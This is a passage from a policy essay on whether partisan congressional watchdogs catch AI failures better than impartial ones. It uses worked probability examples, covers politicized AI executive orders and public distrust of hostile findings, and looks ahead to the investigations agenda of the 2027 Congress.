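The 82% doesn't depend much on the assumption that the watchdogs choose cases independently. If the few cases that a watchdog pursues for the other side are always ones its rival would have pursued anyway, the total is 80%, and if they never are, it is 90%. Independence matters more for failures with no partisan target, where the total could be from 20% to 40%. But that total depends most on the assumption that each watchdog pursues only 20% of such failures. If each pursued 60%, the two together would catch 84%. The parties' work on sexual deepfakes suggests that the true rate is high for some of these harms. It is probably much lower for harms that are hard to see, such as a hiring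 tool that ranks older applicants lower.

The argument is stronger than its critics may expect if watchdogs have limited staff. Suppose that 100 failures hurt each party and 300 hurt neither. Each watchdog then handles 150 cases: 80 that hurt its own party, 10 that hurt the other party, and 60 that hurt neither. Together they catch 82 + 82 + 108 = 272 different failures. Two impartial watchdogs that each picked 150 of the 500 cases at random would catch 255, or 51%, because they would more often investigate the same failure. The partisan pair catches more failures overall but fewer that hurt neither party (108, compared with 153). Whether that is better overall depends on how severe those failures are.

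The example also assumes that both parties have power. Levinson and Pildes (2006) argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* that Congress and the president check each other mainly when different parties control them. If so, the last column of the table describes unified government. The next majority can investigate the neglected failures, but by then the company may have retired the model or deleted the logs.

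These numbers exclude baseless complaints. If each watchdog pursued 40% of its own side's baseless complaints and 5% of the other side's, together they would pursue 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43% of them. Rivalry therefore increases the number of unfounded investigations as well as justified ones, and companies have to respond to both.

### Rules about offense and findings that nobody trusts

Officials who work from their supporters' complaints may write rules about what offends those supporters instead of what does the most damage. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts Biden's order on AI, which warned that irresponsible systems had caused new kinds of harmful discrimination, with Trump's, which treats the emphasis on equity as the problem. Trump's order condemns discrimination by race or sex, but it also says that ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism corrupt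 models. A developer might therefore worry that testing for hidden discrimination will look ideological.

Offense at the other party's conduct can also lead to rules that are too broad. After reading about Republicans' deceptive campaign videos, more Democrats supported halting powerful AI, which would affect much more than deceptive videos.

The other harm is that people may dismiss correct findings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company deliberately slanted its chatbot. An impartial committee would report deliberate slant in 90% of cases where it existed and in 10% where it didn't. Its report should raise that person's belief to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. A hostile committee would also report 90% of the real cases, but it would report deliberate slant in 60% of the others. Its report should raise the belief only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, even if the evidence behind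 this report is excellent. People who can't check the evidence are right to discount the report, so a company that did slant its chatbot escapes some of the blame it deserves.

No study seems to have examined how the public responds to partisan investigations of AI. But politicians do discount each other's evidence. When a technology company made a statement about its past moderation of COVID-19 content, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on Jordan's committee, called it a "coerced confession," according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*. Raskin had reason to be suspicious because the statement contradicted earlier testimony and came within days of a settlement with Trump. But if companies confess to whichever party holds power, it will be hard to tell when a confession is true.

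### What the new Congress could reveal

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will gain the power to subpoena, while Republicans will still run the agencies that buy and regulate AI. A congressional committee can expose a failure but, unlike those agencies, can't fine a company or cancel its contract.

If officials choose cases by severity, the change of control should have little effect on which failures Congress pursues. If they choose by whom the AI slighted, interest in slights against conservatives should drop sharply and interest in slights against Democrats should rise. The clearest evidence would come from committees that faced similar failures before and after January.

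Early signs are mixed. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track what lawmakers have promised, including a category for Musk and his companies. But the most recent promises concern the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls and its decision, made with input from senior government officials, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Several Republicans also demanded answers, including Senator John Curtis, who asked who in the government had given input. National security, like child safety, seems to give members of the president's party a reason to ask awkward questions.

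A subpoena to xAI would be weak evidence of bias by itself. In *Where Do We Go From Here*, published before the election, the law firm King & Spalding predicted that Democrats would turn to private companies when the administration refused to hand over documents. If the Pentagon won't produce its agreement with xAI, the company is the obvious place to look, whoever owns it. The firm also predicted that Democrats would seek "examples and narratives" with which to criticize the administration, so they may have both reasons for a subpoena.

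Jawboning, in which officials press companies to suppress content, offers a better test because each party has condemned it when the other was in power. In *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, Wiley expects both parties to keep investigating it, with Democrats concentrating on the Federal Communications Commission's treatment of broadcasters. If a Democratic chair then demanded that xAI explain an unflattering ranking of Democratic presidents, the chair would be doing what Bailey did. Asking Google how Gemma came to accuse Blackburn of a crime would instead mean pursuing a severe failure that hurt the other party, which officials of either party have rarely done.
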